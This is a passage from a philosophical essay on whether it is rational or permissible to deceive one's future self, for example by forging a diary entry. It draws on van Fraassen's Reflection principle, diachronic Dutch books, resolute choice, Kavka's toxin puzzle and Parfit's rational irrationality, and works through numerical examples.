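Akerlof and Dickens's main example is workers in a dangerous job who would rather not live in fear. Suppose several years of fear would reduce a worker's welfare by 3 units, and protective equipment that becomes available later would raise it by 2, after subtracting the price. A worker who decides that the job is safe avoids the fear but then sees no reason to buy the equipment. This worker gains 3 and loses 2, so the false belief is worth having. A law requiring everyone to use the equipment would give the worker both benefits. Akerlof and Dickens used this kind of reasoning to explain how safety laws could help people who would not choose the protection for themselves.

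The worker's loss comes from a single decision, but many decisions are a matter of degree. Markus Brunnermeier and Jonathan Parker showed in *Optimal Expectations* (2005) why such decisions favour at least a little optimism. In their model, people enjoy looking forward to good outcomes and make the best decisions they can given their beliefs. Slight optimism makes the future more pleasant to think about and moves their decisions only slightly away from the best ones, which does very little harm.

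For example, suppose a person with no present bias chooses how much effort, x, to put into a project, from 0 to 1. The effort subtracts 5x² from their payoff, and success adds 10x. The true chance of success is one half, so the best choice is x = 0.5, which gives an average payoff of 1.25. A person who thinks the chance is q will choose x = q and expect a payoff of 5q². Suppose also that looking forward to a payoff is worth a fifth as much as receiving it.

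| Believed chance of success | Pleasure of anticipation | Actual average payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (the truth) | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1.50 |
| 0.55 | 0.30 | 1.24 | 1.54 |
| 0.625 | 0.39 | 1.17 | 1.56 |
| 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 1.44 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

If the person overestimates their chances by a small amount e, the gain in anticipation is about e, while the loss from working too hard is 5e². At e = 0.05, the gain is about four times the loss. As e increases, the loss grows faster than the gain, so the best belief in this example is 0.625. A person who is certain of success enjoys looking forward to it but exhausts themselves for an average payoff of 0.

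This argument only works for someone who enjoys anticipation and does not mind disappointment too much. *Language-based Games* (Bjorndahl, Halpern and Pass, 2013) gives an example that favours low expectations. Bob is due a pay rise, and his happiness is the size of the rise plus the amount by which it exceeds the smallest rise he thought possible. If he gets 5 cents an hour and had thought he might get only 2, his happiness is 5 + 3 = 8. If he had been sure of getting at least 5, it would be 5. An earlier self who wanted Bob to be happy on the day of the announcement would make him pessimistic, but might make him optimistic if he had months to look forward to the rise.

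A person can sometimes get a pleasant belief by making it true. In another example by Bjorndahl and colleagues, Alice has a library book due tomorrow. Returning it today is worth −1 to her. Waiting is worth 1 if she believes she will return it tomorrow and −5 if she doesn't believe this. She could enjoy the evening by falsely assuring herself that she will remember, but she might then have to pay a fine. If she puts the book on top of her keys, she has good reason to believe she will return it.

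Nothing that simple would raise the project's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.625. Brunnermeier and Parker don't suppose that people consciously calculate how optimistic to be. Someone who did would have to start from the true figure and then forget it, perhaps through the kind of motivated forgetting that experiments suggest.

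## What to believe now about beliefs one has arranged to be false

Someone who plants a false entry in her own diary knows the truth and knows that she will later believe something else. A person's later opinion usually deserves some respect, because by then they will have learned more, but she has arranged for hers to be wrong. Suppose her meeting is on Tuesday and she has entered it under Wednesday. She expects that by next week she will have forgotten the trick and will be 90 percent sure the meeting is on Wednesday.

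### Treating a later self as an expert

In 1984 the philosopher Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle called Reflection, which links a person's present credences, or degrees of belief, to their later ones. Christensen (2007), in *Epistemic Self-Respect*, writes it as

p0(A given p1(A) = n) = n

where A is any claim, p0 is the person's credence now and p1 is their credence later. In words, on the assumption that I will later believe A to degree n, I should believe it to degree n now. If I don't know what I will think, my present credence should be the average of the credences I might come to have, weighted by how likely each one is.

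Christensen compares this to trusting a weather forecaster. If I consider her an expert on rain and hear that she puts the chance at 70 percent, I will too. Under Reflection, I should treat my later self the same way, which makes sense if that self will have seen more evidence and thought about it properly.

*Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens* (van Fraassen 1995) describes another forecaster, who announces a 50 percent chance of rain in the evening and updates the figure overnight for the morning news. If every possible overnight reading would bring the figure below 20 percent, the evening forecast is flawed, since he could have lowered it without waiting.

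The examiner who says "go" or "stop" gives people no reason to break Reflection, because Bayes plausibility makes their possible later credences average to their present one. But the diary keeper's credence in Wednesday is close to 0 now, and she expects it to be 0.9 next week. To obey Reflection, she would have to become 90 percent sure of Wednesday as soon as she expected the trick to work. She would then think she had probably written down the right day. So nobody can obey Reflection while knowingly planting a record they expect to fool them.

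### A bet she is sure to lose

Van Fraassen's original argument for Reflection was that anyone who breaks it will accept bets that are certain to lose money. Today the diary keeper thinks a ticket that pays 1 if the meeting is on Wednesday is worthless, so she sells it to a bookmaker for almost nothing. Next week, with a credence of 0.9 that the meeting is on Wednesday, she thinks 0.90 is a fair price and buys it back. Because she has sold and bought the same ticket, she is almost 0.90 poorer whatever day the meeting is on.

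The bookmaker needs to know only how her credence will change, not the date of the meeting. He can profit even if she gives the trick only an even chance of working. He makes the ticket sale void if the trick fails, and adds a side bet that pays her 0.45 if it works and costs her 0.45 if it doesn't. If the trick works, she loses 0.90 on the ticket and wins back 0.45. If it fails, she loses 0.45 on the side bet and makes no further bets. She considers each bet fair when she makes it, but is certain to lose 0.45 overall.

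This doesn't obviously make her irrational. Christensen argued in 1991 that holding conflicting beliefs at different times is no more a fault than disagreeing with someone else. A bookmaker could make the same profit from two friends who share their money, by buying the ticket from the one who thinks the meeting is on Tuesday and selling it to the one who thinks it is on Wednesday, even if neither friend is irrational. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, holds more generally that, in judging whether people are rational, we should treat their relation to their later selves as not importantly different from their relation to other people.

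In *Distorted Reflection*, Briggs (2009) thinks that Christensen's reply goes too far. People reason and make plans over time, which they could hardly do if their earlier and later selves had no more in common than strangers. In Briggs's view, rationality should let people change their minds, but not in ways that make no sense from their present point of view.

The diary keeper's losses also come almost entirely from her later belief. If she refused to sell the ticket today, she would still pay 0.90 next week for a ticket she now knows is worthless. The sale only removes her chance of a payout if she is wrong about Tuesday. Raising her present credence to 0.9 would defeat the bookmaker, because she would then demand 0.90 for the ticket today, but she would also be wrong about the date for a week longer. She would do better to keep her accurate belief and make sure she can't bet on the date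 next week.

### Drugs, dinners and the Sirens

Christensen's best-known counterexample to Reflection is an imaginary drug called LSQ, which makes people 99 percent sure that they can fly by flapping their arms. If you are certain that you will take it tomorrow, Reflection requires you to be 99 percent sure today that you will be able to fly. But the drug would make you believe this whether or not it was true, so your future confidence is no evidence for it.

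Reflection also fails in cases of ordinary forgetting. William Talbott imagined someone eating spaghetti who expects to forget this particular dinner but to remember that they ate spaghetti one night in ten. Their later credence that they had spaghetti tonight will be 0.1, so under Reflection their credence should be 0.1 now, while they are eating it.

Distrusting a belief one holds now is much stranger than distrusting one that one will hold later. A person can sensibly say "The meeting is on Tuesday, but next week I'll think it's on Wednesday," whereas "The meeting is on Tuesday, but I think it's on Wednesday" is an example of what philosophers call Moore's paradox. Christensen nevertheless argues that people may sometimes have to distrust even their present credences. Suppose psychologists persuade him that, like millions of others, he probably has a credence of about 0.0001 that he is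 the Messiah. Even assuming they are right, he should put the chance at less than one in a million. If a person can reasonably disagree with a credence they have today, it is hard to object to the diary keeper's disagreement with one she will have next week.

In his 1995 article, van Fraassen defended Reflection without relying on bets. He accepted that Ulysses seems to be a counterexample. Ulysses now believes that steering toward the rocks would be disastrous, but he expects to believe, when he hears the Sirens, that it would lead to peace and happiness. If he is rational and his beliefs violate Reflection, the principle is wrong.

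Van Fraassen's defence depends on how much control the person will have. A drug, a hypnotist or the Sirens' song may leave someone unable to form a considered opinion. What they say in that state doesn't express their own opinion, so Reflection doesn't apply, just as it doesn't apply to a time when they will be dead. People who will still be in control can commit themselves to changing their minds only for good reasons. He imagines a scientist who discovers that a dietary deficiency causes belief in materialism, and that her own diet will have this deficiency for the next five years. She should say that, having been warned, she will take care not to let the diet determine what she believes, rather than calmly predict that she will become a materialist.

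He compares this to answering a marriage proposal by saying that you fully intend to marry the person, and that 78 percent of such intentions lead to marriage. Someone who answers this way treats their own commitment as a statistic. He thinks a person who merely predicts that they will believe something for bad reasons has likewise given up responsibility for their opinions.

This defence doesn't cover the diary keeper. Next week she will be sober and in control of her reasoning, so the belief will be her own. She also can't say that she will take care to avoid the error, because she has just arranged it. Van Fraassen would have to say that she has stopped managing her opinions rationally. He allows that people sometimes prefer to do this, and says such lapses are normal and, other things being equal, permissible. But even if she was wrong to write the entry, that doesn't make the meeting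 more likely to be on Wednesday.

### Expecting to be wrong

Briggs explains why the betting argument is weaker than it looks by distinguishing incoherence from self-doubt. Suppose a man is 60 percent sure that a meeting is on Tuesday and also 60 percent sure that it is on Wednesday. He will pay 1.20 for two tickets, one for each day, that each pay 1 if the meeting is on that day. At most one ticket can pay, so he loses money whichever day the meeting is on. His credences are incoherent because they conflict with each other. Self-doubt is the suspicion that one's beliefs are, or will become, incoherent, and that suspicion may be correct.

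Briggs holds a person's bets fixed and checks whether they would lose in every possible situation, including ones where the person believed something different. Suppose the diary keeper who gives her trick an even chance finds that it fails. She has made only the side bet and a void ticket sale, and has lost 0.45. If the trick had worked, those same two bets would have left her 0.45 better off. To guarantee a loss in that case too, the bookmaker has to sell her the ticket again next week, and she will buy it only if she has been fooled. The bets therefore show that she doubts herself, not that her current beliefs contradict each other.

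*Diachronic Dutch Books* raises two difficulties for this account. The first, which directly affects the diary keeper, is that someone who is certain to forget is certain to update badly, and Briggs ought to call such a person incoherent. Briggs does say that people who knowingly take LSQ for its other effects are choosing incoherence and should expect it. If the diary keeper is sure that her trick will work, her two selves will be incoherent as a pair. She can prevent this by correcting the diary, but not by changing what she thinks about the date.

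The other difficulty concerns people who will know their own later credence, perhaps because they have to name a price for a bet. Under Briggs's test, they are incoherent merely for suspecting that they might update badly. In correspondence, Briggs accepted this result and said that coherent people must be certain they will update correctly. The article replies that this demands too much. A chess spectator may quickly and correctly work out which player can force checkmate without being quite certain of her reasoning. The article concludes that the betting argument for Reflection and the similar one for the standard rule of updating must either both succeed or both fail.

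Other philosophers separate the two arguments differently. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (2016) finds that, if people aren't assumed to be infallible, those who break Reflection but still update by the standard rule face no sure loss. People who update in any other way do face one. This result doesn't protect the diary keeper, because forgetting the date isn't updating by the standard rule. *Dutch Books, Coherence, and Logical Consistency* counts people as incoherent only if they would accept bets that lose under any interpretation of the claims involved. By that definition the argument for Reflection fails, but the question of updating remains open. These philosophers disagree about what makes betting losses a sign of irrationality, but none of their accounts gives the diary keeper a reason to believe the Wednesday date now.

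### When Reflection does apply

Briggs proposes a restricted principle, Qualified Reflection, which tells people to follow the original formula only if they are certain of two things:

- They will update by conditionalization. After learning some evidence, their credence in a claim will be the credence they now have in it on the assumption that the evidence is true.
- The evidence they update on will be true.

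Under some idealising assumptions, such as that people know their own present credences, Briggs proves this principle from the laws of probability. People are rarely certain of either condition, but those who are nearly certain should come close to obeying Reflection.

How close your credence now should be to your later credence depends on the error you expect. Suppose your friend Persi, a magician, is about to tell you how a fair coin landed. You are 90 percent sure that he knows, and otherwise he will guess. He is so persuasive that you will be certain of whatever he says. If you become certain of heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knew and a 5 percent chance that he guessed correctly. So assuming that you will become certain of heads, your credence in heads now should be 0.95. You subtract from your later credence of 1 the 0.05 by which you expect it to be too high, while the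 diary keeper has to subtract the whole 0.9.

Many of the methods for steering a later self break the condition about updating, but in different ways.

| Case | What happens to the later self | Does Reflection apply? |
|---|---|---|
| The examiner's "go" or "stop" | It hears a true signal and knows the rule | Yes |
| A clock with an unknown random error | It allows for the error it knows about | Yes |
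| The diary keeper, and Sammy with his invented past | Memory loss: it forgets the truth and the forgery | No |
| Conlon's participants, who talked about their successes | Misleading evidence: its memories are accurate but one-sided, and it barely corrects for this | No |
| Nick, who goes to Harvard to become an evolutionist | Changed standards: it judges evidence differently | It depends on how he regards the change |

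One could also say that the diary keeper breaks Reflection's condition about true evidence, since her later self's evidence is false if it is "the meeting is on Wednesday". If her evidence is only "the diary has the meeting on Wednesday", it is true, but Reflection still doesn't apply, because she has forgotten why she wrote that.

Whether people can accept a later belief shaped by forgetting depends on whether they have already heard the news. In the earlier example, where people forget bad news half the time, a suspicious later self with a blank memory has a credence of one third in high ability. Before any news arrives, people can accept that figure because it is right on average, so Reflection holds even though they expect to forget. Once they have heard the bad news, they know that their ability is low, and a later credence of one third is too high.

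Nick resembles one of Briggs's examples, an agnostic who expects to become a believer if she enrols at a university where the professors think people may choose their beliefs. Her future faith is no evidence for God if she thinks the university will spoil her judgement, but she should already give it some weight if she thinks she will learn there to notice evidence she has been missing. The young Nick expected to be persuaded of something false at Harvard, so he could consistently keep rejecting evolution until he went. If he had expected to see good evidence for evolution there, he would have had to start believing in it before he left.

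Reflection can also require an unwelcome change of mind. Briggs describes a scientist at a small-town university who thinks she has made a great discovery. She knows that most scientists in her position come to doubt such discoveries within three months, and that their doubts are justified. Briggs says she should lower her confidence now if she expects to respond properly to true evidence that isn't misleading. Unlike the diary keeper, who can dismiss her future belief because she knows how it will come about, the scientist can't dismiss her future doubts merely because she doesn't share them yet.

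### How far the later self should trust its notes

The later self has the opposite problem, because it has forgotten something that the earlier self knew. Spohn (2023), in *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, proposes a backward-looking version of Reflection for such cases:

p1(A given p0(A) = n) = n

People should defer to their earlier beliefs if they think they were in a better position to judge then, for example because they have since forgotten something or drunk too much. If the diary keeper learned on Tuesday morning that she had once been certain of Tuesday, she should believe it again, whatever is written in the diary.

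Spohn lets each person judge which of their positions is better, but this may not settle a dispute between a person's earlier and later selves. The young Nick thinks his later self will have been corrupted, and the older Nick thinks his earlier self was ignorant, so neither will defer to the other.

The diary keeper's later self is willing to defer to her earlier self, but she can see only what her earlier self wrote, not what she believed. How much she should trust the entry depends on how often she forges entries and when she has a reason to.

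Suppose she knows that 20 of her last 1,000 entries were forgeries. She doesn't know which ones, but she knows that 18 of them were among the 50 entries for meetings she had wanted to miss.

| Kind of entry | Number | Forged | Share she can trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meetings she wanted to miss | 50 | 18 | 64% |
| Everything else | 950 | 2 | 99.8% |
| All entries | 1,000 | 20 | 98% |

With a forgery rate of 2 percent, she can rely on the diary for a dentist's appointment. But if she remembers having wanted to miss this meeting, she should be only 64 percent sure of the date in the diary. Suppose that missing a meeting is 10 times as bad for her as ringing the organiser to check. For an entry she had a motive to forge, relying on the diary is on average 3.6 times as bad as ringing, so she should ring. For the others it is about 0.02 times as bad, so she needn't.

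She can also consider which mistakes would have suited her earlier self. If she had wanted to miss a meeting, she would have entered a date that was too late, so an entry for today is more trustworthy than one for tomorrow.

Even a later self who correctly allows for forgery can't fully protect herself. A credence of 64 percent is right on average for the 50 entries she had a motive to forge. But an earlier self who has just forged one of them knows that it is false, and still expects to be 64 percent sure of it later. The bookmaker's profit on the ticket therefore only falls from 0.90 to 0.64. She also now doubts the 32 honest entries as much as the forged ones.

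The later self can make this allowance only if she remembers her motive. If she has forgotten that she wanted to miss the meeting, she has to trust the diary entry at 98 percent, like any other. The expected loss from relying on it is then 0.2, which is less than the loss from making a phone call, so she stays at home on Tuesday even though she knows she sometimes forges entries.

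## Whether it is rational to mislead one's later self

The diary keeper stays at home on Tuesday because she trusts an entry she forged. She reasons well that day, and when she forged the entry she may have been right that it would get her what she wanted. Yet she has deliberately worked against herself. Whether this is irrational depends on whether we are judging her belief, the forgery or her life as a whole.

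The belief is the easiest to defend. Parfit (2001), in *Rationality and Reasons*, holds that people's reasons come from facts, but that what it is rational for them to do depends on their beliefs. It may be rational for a man who falsely believes that his hotel is on fire to jump into the canal, although he has no reason to. Similarly, it is rational for the diary keeper to stay at home, even if she has every reason to be at the meeting.

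The diary keeper's forgery is a practical act, so its rationality depends on what she wants and what she can expect. Correia (2014), in *From Self-Deception to Self-Control*, notes that decision theorists usually call an act rational if it fits the agent's preferences, whether or not it serves the truth. By that standard, a dying patient can have good practical reasons to believe she will recover, even though her evidence is against it. The diary keeper avoids this conflict because she doesn't yet hold the false belief when she has a practical reason to want it, and by the time she holds it, her evidence supports it.

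That leaves her life as a whole, in which one self has worked to thwart another. Darwall says a theory of rationality can start either from what rational conduct should achieve or from an ideal of the rational person. Someone who takes the first approach will ask whether the forgery works, while someone who takes the second may ask why a rational person would need it.

### Planning around the later self

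Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, imagines a Ulysses who works in an office in Troy and has to pass his favourite bar, the Sirens, on his way home. He would rather have dinner with Penelope and a good night's sleep, but he knows that if he goes near the bar, his friends will call him over and he won't be home in time.

A naive Ulysses walks towards the bar, expecting to refuse a beer. A sophisticated Ulysses predicts that he will give in, so he takes another street, which is an example of what Strotz calls consistent planning. A resolute Ulysses walks past the bar even though he now wants a beer.

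A sophisticated chooser treats the later self's behaviour as a fact to plan around, and misleading that self as one tool among others. Suppose the detour takes ten minutes, and an evening at the bar is as bad for Ulysses as losing 40 minutes. He could instead put a false note in his calendar saying that the bar is closed. If the note fails one time in five, his expected loss is 8 minutes, so the note is better than the detour. If it fails one time in three, his expected loss is about 13 minutes, so he should take the detour. On this reasoning, the fact that the note is false is not itself a reason against using it.

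### Carrying out the plan without a trick

A sophisticated chooser has to give up any plan that their later self won't want to carry out. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, thinks giving up such plans is a mistake, and uses two farmers as an example. One needs help with his harvest next week, and his neighbour will need help a week later. But the first farmer is about to retire to Florida, so once he has been helped, he gains nothing by helping in return. The neighbour can tell whether he sincerely intends to return the help, and won't help unless he does.

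Suppose a farmer gains 5 by receiving help and loses 2 by giving it. If the farmers help each other, each gains 3, and if neither helps, each gains 0. The first farmer would gain 5 by taking the help and leaving, but he can't choose that plan, because a sincere assurance requires him to intend to keep it.

Gauthier imagines an objector who agrees that returning the help would be irrational, but advises the farmer to plant in himself the belief that returning it is rational. The farmer could then give a sincere assurance and gain 3. Gauthier replies that the farmer doesn't need to believe anything false. He argues that we should judge a way of deliberating by all its consequences, including the assurances it makes possible. Deliberating in a way that leads the farmer to keep his word is worth 3, so on Gauthier's view it is rational, and the belief the objector wanted to plant is true.

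Edward McClennen also defends resolute choice, but he looks for a plan that a person can justify both when making it and when carrying it out. According to *McClennen on Resolute Choice*, he argues that coordinating over time saves resources that the person values at both times. In the project example with an even chance of success, the later self loses 0.5 by working. If the earlier self would otherwise hire a supervisor who forces the later self to work and charges it 0.4, the later self loses 0.9. Both selves would then prefer resolve to the supervisor. But if the later self could idle without losing anything, resolve leaves it 0.5 worse off, and the argument fails.

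Michael Bratman adds a test of regret, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007). A planner should consider how they will see the plan once it is complete, and usually shouldn't abandon it if they would later regret doing so. If the diary keeper will be glad afterwards that she missed the meeting, she has some reason to stay at home on Tuesday even if she knows the date. If she will be sorry she missed it, her plan was a poor one whether or not she used a false entry to carry it out.

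Defenders of resolute choice therefore think that rational people seldom need to trick themselves. But this doesn't settle what people should do if they know they will waver. A drinker who has broken every earlier resolution may be rational to take the detour, or even to write the false note, although a more resolute person would need neither.

### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka, 1983) describes a case in which even a strong incentive doesn't seem to produce resolve. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. If a brain scanner detects the intention, the money will reach your account in the morning, and you can keep it without drinking the toxin.

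You would gladly be ill for a day for a million dollars. But by the afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking the toxin won't change that. You will have no reason to drink it and a good reason not to. You can foresee this at midnight, so you don't expect to drink it, and it is hard to see how you could intend to. Kavka concludes that a person's reasons for acting limit what they can intend, much as their evidence limits what they can believe.

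Gauthier and McClennen reply that if adopting the plan to drink was good for you, it is rational to carry it out, and that once you recognise this you can form the intention. You then receive the money, drink the toxin and become ill. Many philosophers find it absurd that drinking the toxin could be rational when you already have the money.

You might try to plant a belief instead. If you came to think that the billionaire would take the money back from anyone who didn't drink, you would have a reason to drink and could easily intend to. Kavka's billionaire forbids this kind of solution with a contract that rules out hypnotists, outside incentives such as a bet, and forgetting the main facts of the situation. Without these rules, the trick could work, but you would have to forget by midnight that you had invented the story, while the diary keeper has much longer to forget.

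*Intentions, Reasons, and Beliefs* (Mele 1992) uses two brothers to examine what prevents someone from intending to drink the toxin. One brother, Fred, puts the toxin in his favourite afternoon drink, tea, confident that he will forget it by the next day. At midnight he can intend to drink the toxin unknowingly with his tea, although he sees no reason to drink toxin. He fails to collect the money only because he has broken the rule against forgetting.

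Ted believes that an evil genius makes him drink any non-lethal toxin left near him. He expects to drink this one whatever he does, so he decides that he might as well intend to. Mele suggests that the rest of us may be unable to form this intention because we believe we won't drink the toxin, and a person can't intend to do something that they think they probably won't do. Planting a belief in an evil genius would remove that obstacle without supplying a reason to drink. But Ted's state of mind may not be a real intention. Many philosophers hold that people act intentionally only when they act for a reason, and Ted has no reason to drink.

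People may also get around such puzzles without planning to. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry suggests that someone might fear being jinxed if they took the money and didn't drink, which would make it easy to intend to drink. But a person who deliberately invented the jinx would have to forget inventing it, like anyone who relies on a record they forged.

### Making oneself irrational

Outside Kavka's rules, a person may have good reason to interfere with their own mind. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagines that an armed robber breaks into his house, orders him to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one unless he does. Ignoring the threat would endanger the children, but giving him the gold wouldn't make the family safe either, because he will probably kill them anyway to stop them from describing his car to the police.

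Parfit drinks a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He is soon reeling about the room, telling the robber, "I love my children. So please kill them." Threats and torture no longer affect what he does. The robber can't get the safe open, and has less reason to fear that Parfit will note his licence plate number, so his best course is to flee.

Parfit concludes that it was rational to take the drug, although what he does under its influence is irrational. He calls this rational irrationality, meaning that a motive can be worth acquiring even if it leads to irrational acts.

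Gauthier disagreed, saying that the crazy acts were themselves rational because they convinced the robber. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, changes the case to remove this benefit. The robber sees him take the drug and already knows what it does. Parfit then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them, which achieves nothing. On Gauthier's view, burning them is still rational because it comes from a disposition that is good for him to have. Parfit finds that very hard to believe, and his revised case is persuasive.

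Parfit also rejects the idea that a belief about rationality must be true if it is useful. Suppose a demon rewards people for believing that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and wears a pink bow tie. They would have a practical reason to acquire this belief, but no evidence for it. If Parfit is right, Gauthier's farmer may have good reason to believe that he should return the help, but this doesn't show that he should return it.

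Parfit uses the example of Kate, a writer, to separate judgements about acts from judgements about people. Her strongest desire is for her books to be as good as possible, so she sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. She thinks these acts are irrational because they are bad for her. But without that desire her work would bore her, and her life would be worse overall. She can therefore say that she acts irrationally without being an irrational person.

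Defending the diary keeper takes a weaker claim than Parfit's, because her later self is misinformed but not irrational. If it can be rational to make oneself insane for a quarter of an hour, it can also be rational to make oneself wrong about a date. But in Parfit's example his family was in mortal danger and he had no better option, whereas the diary keeper could have declined the meeting.

### Treating the later self as another person

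Hedden, who compares a later self to another person, would deny that the diary keeper must be irrational because her two selves are at odds. Deceiving another person may be wrong, but it isn't a failure of reasoning, so deceiving a later self needn't be one either. Hedden's reason is that rationality concerns what makes sense from a person's present point of view, which may no longer include what they thought or wanted last month.

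Abelard Podgorski has objected that reasoning takes time, so rationality must include rules about how reasoning unfolds. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden grants that there may be such rules, but only if they derive from more basic rules about single moments.

If Hedden is right, we need another explanation for why some inconsistency over time looks so foolish. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality, Why Does It Seem Like There Are?*, offers one based on two imaginary game shows. In the first, a contestant knows that one box holds a beach holiday and the other a ski holiday. She is to put a $50 voucher in one box and then choose which box to take home. She slightly prefers the beach, so she puts the voucher in that box. A moment later she changes her mind and takes the ski holiday without the voucher.

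In the second show, she doesn't know which box holds which holiday. She puts the voucher in the box with a five-in-six chance of holding the one she prefers, but it holds the other. She then learns where the holidays are and takes her favourite without the voucher. Both contestants could have had the same holiday and $50 more, but only the first seems irrational.

Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a flattering and plausible story about themselves. Others prefer to cooperate with someone who is predictable and doesn't lose bets, and over time we have come to care about having such a story for its own sake. The first contestant could have hidden her change of heart by taking the beach holiday, but the second couldn't hide her bad luck because the audience knew the odds. If the first contestant cares about her story, we can criticise her for serving her own present aims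 badly, without appealing to a rule about consistency over time.

This may also explain why the diary keeper seems divided against herself. As long as nobody finds out, she can plausibly say she mixed up two dates. But readers of the example know about the forgery, and see someone whose plans even she can't rely on. Doody adds that we are more forgiving when the stakes are high, when years have passed or when a choice changes who someone is. That fits Nick, the creationist who went to Harvard to become an evolutionist. His change of mind looks less foolish than forging an appointment. The evolutionary background to this account is speculative, and Doody doesn't claim to have shown that there are no rules of consistency over time.

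### When the trick backfires

On any of these views, a particular trick can still be a bad idea, because a false belief can affect decisions that the earlier self wasn't thinking about. Correia discusses Donald Davidson's example of Carlos, who is likely to fail his driving test but persuades himself that he will pass. He feels better but has less reason to practise.

A false "0.9" in a notebook can do similar damage. If true ability is 0.4, the entry gets the later self to do the project, which the earlier self values at 1. But the later self will also take on other projects with the same payoff that take 4.4 in effort, because it values the chance of success at ½ × 9 = 4.5. Each of these is really worth 4 − 4.4 = −0.4, so three of them more than cancel the gain. A wrong date for one meeting is safer, since it affects few other decisions and soon stops mattering.

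The earlier self also can't foresee everything the later self will learn before acting. Parfit imagines being stranded on an island with someone who tries to enslave him with threats. He protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then the other man, in a momentary lapse, threatens to blow them both up unless Parfit hands over a coconut. Parfit will ignore this threat too, and die because of a disposition that was worth acquiring.

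Suppose that missing the meeting is normally worth 1 to the diary keeper, but there is a 5 percent chance that her job will turn out to depend on it, in which case missing it is worth −30. The forgery is then worth 0.95 − 1.5 = −0.55. With these payoffs, it is worthwhile only if the chance that her job will depend on the meeting is below about 3 percent. If she had instead agreed to pay a fine of 2 for attending, and this was enough to keep her away from an ordinary meeting, she could still attend when her job was at stake. That arrangement is worth 0.95 − 0.1 = 0.85.

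Resolute people can also respond to new information. Gauthier thinks a person should keep an assurance only if they still expect to do better by keeping it than if they had never given it. Someone who has offered $100 for an object worth that much to them should pay, even if they learn that the seller would have taken $50. Someone who forgot about an important interview and promised to attend a trivial meeting "come what may" should break the promise. A deceived later self can't apply this test, because it doesn't know that there is a plan to reconsider.

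The earlier self may also be the one with the worse judgement. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2026), a lecture that shares its title with Elster's book, Krzysztof Pelc asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust. In Homer they have Circe's warning, but most people have no such guidance. Someone planning a project well in advance may estimate the effort at 3 when it will really be 5.5. With an even chance of success, the work is then worth −0.5 even by the earlier self's standards, and the later self would be right to refuse it.

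In the diary case, the later self may not be biased at all. The earlier self wants to avoid something unpleasant and expects the later self to feel obliged to go. That sense of obligation may be the better judgement. If someone had tied the later self to a chair on Tuesday, she could at least have argued. But she doesn't know what has happened, so she can't object, and the earlier self never learns whether it was mistaken.

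Finally, successfully tricking oneself may make later plans harder to keep. The forum post *On Defecting On Yourself* describes a runner who keeps going by swearing that he will stop at the next lamppost, then picking another when he gets there. The post objects that people can get things done only if they can trust their past selves. The runner seems to manage, perhaps because he never needs his promise about the lamppost to be true. But a person who comes to suspect their own records can no longer rely on the honest ones either.

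### Whose preferences count

In the project example, the forgery looks attractive partly because the values of 1.2, 1.5 and 2.0 measure only what the earlier self wants. The later self values working at 4.5 − 3 = 1.5 if its ability is 0.9, and at 2 − 3 = −1 if its ability is 0.4. The table uses these figures for the case in which ability is 0.9 with probability 0.2 and 0.4 otherwise. The later self's column shows how well it does by its own standards, given its true ability.

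| Arrangement | Value to the earlier self | Value to the later self | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The full truth | 1.2 | 0.3 | 1.5 |
| The examiner's honest rule | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 |
| A planted "0.9" that the later self believes | 2.0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |

If the two selves' preferences count equally, the lie is no better than the truth, because every time the lie gets a low-ability person to work, the earlier self gains 1 and the later self loses 1. The truth is best if the later self's preferences count for more than the earlier self's, and the lie is best if they count for less.

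This tie depends on the scale of the earlier self's figures, which leave out β. Including β would halve them and make telling the truth the better option. Leaving it out can be defended because the earlier self then weighs effort and payoff equally, as an impartial adviser would. A third self, at date 2, receives any payoff after the effort is over and so would always want the work done. Counting every self equally might therefore favour the lie.

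Carrillo and Mariotti's result about strategic ignorance avoids this problem, because stopping early can leave all of a person's successive selves better off. In the project example, the two selves wouldn't both support planting a record. McClennen would want a plan that both selves could defend, and the later self couldn't defend this one if it knew the facts. On Hedden's view, a person isn't rationally required to give her later self's preferences any special weight. An earlier self that doesn't care about them can ignore them without being irrational, just as it could ignore a stranger's, though it may still be doing something wrong.

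## Whether it is permissible to mislead one's later self

Someone who secretly wrote a wrong date in a friend's diary, so that the friend missed a meeting, would wrong the friend. A person who writes a wrong date in her own diary to make herself miss a meeting does the same thing to herself. Whether she wrongs anyone depends on whether people can owe themselves anything. A person can owe someone else a duty that concerns her own life. For example, if she promises a friend that she will stop smoking and then lights a cigarette, she wrongs the friend. Her later self has a complaint of its own only if her earlier self owed it something.

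### One person, who agreed

The simplest defence of the forgery is that the forger and the reader are the same person, and that she chose it herself. In 1959 the philosopher Marcus Singer argued that nobody can have duties to themselves at all. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out Singer's three premises:

- Whenever one person owes another a duty, the second person holds a right against the first.
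- Anyone who holds such a right can give it up, which ends the duty.
- Nobody can release themselves from a duty.

If I had a duty to myself, I would have a right against myself and could give up that right whenever I liked. By the third premise, this is impossible, so I have no such duty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* traces the idea back to Hobbes, who held that the law doesn't bind a sovereign because he can repeal it when he pleases.

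Muñoz rejects the third premise. He follows G. A. Cohen, who replied to Hobbes that a law binds the sovereign until he repeals it. In the same way, a student who is free to drop a class still has to attend until she signs the form. Muñoz concludes that people can have duties to themselves and can also release themselves from them.

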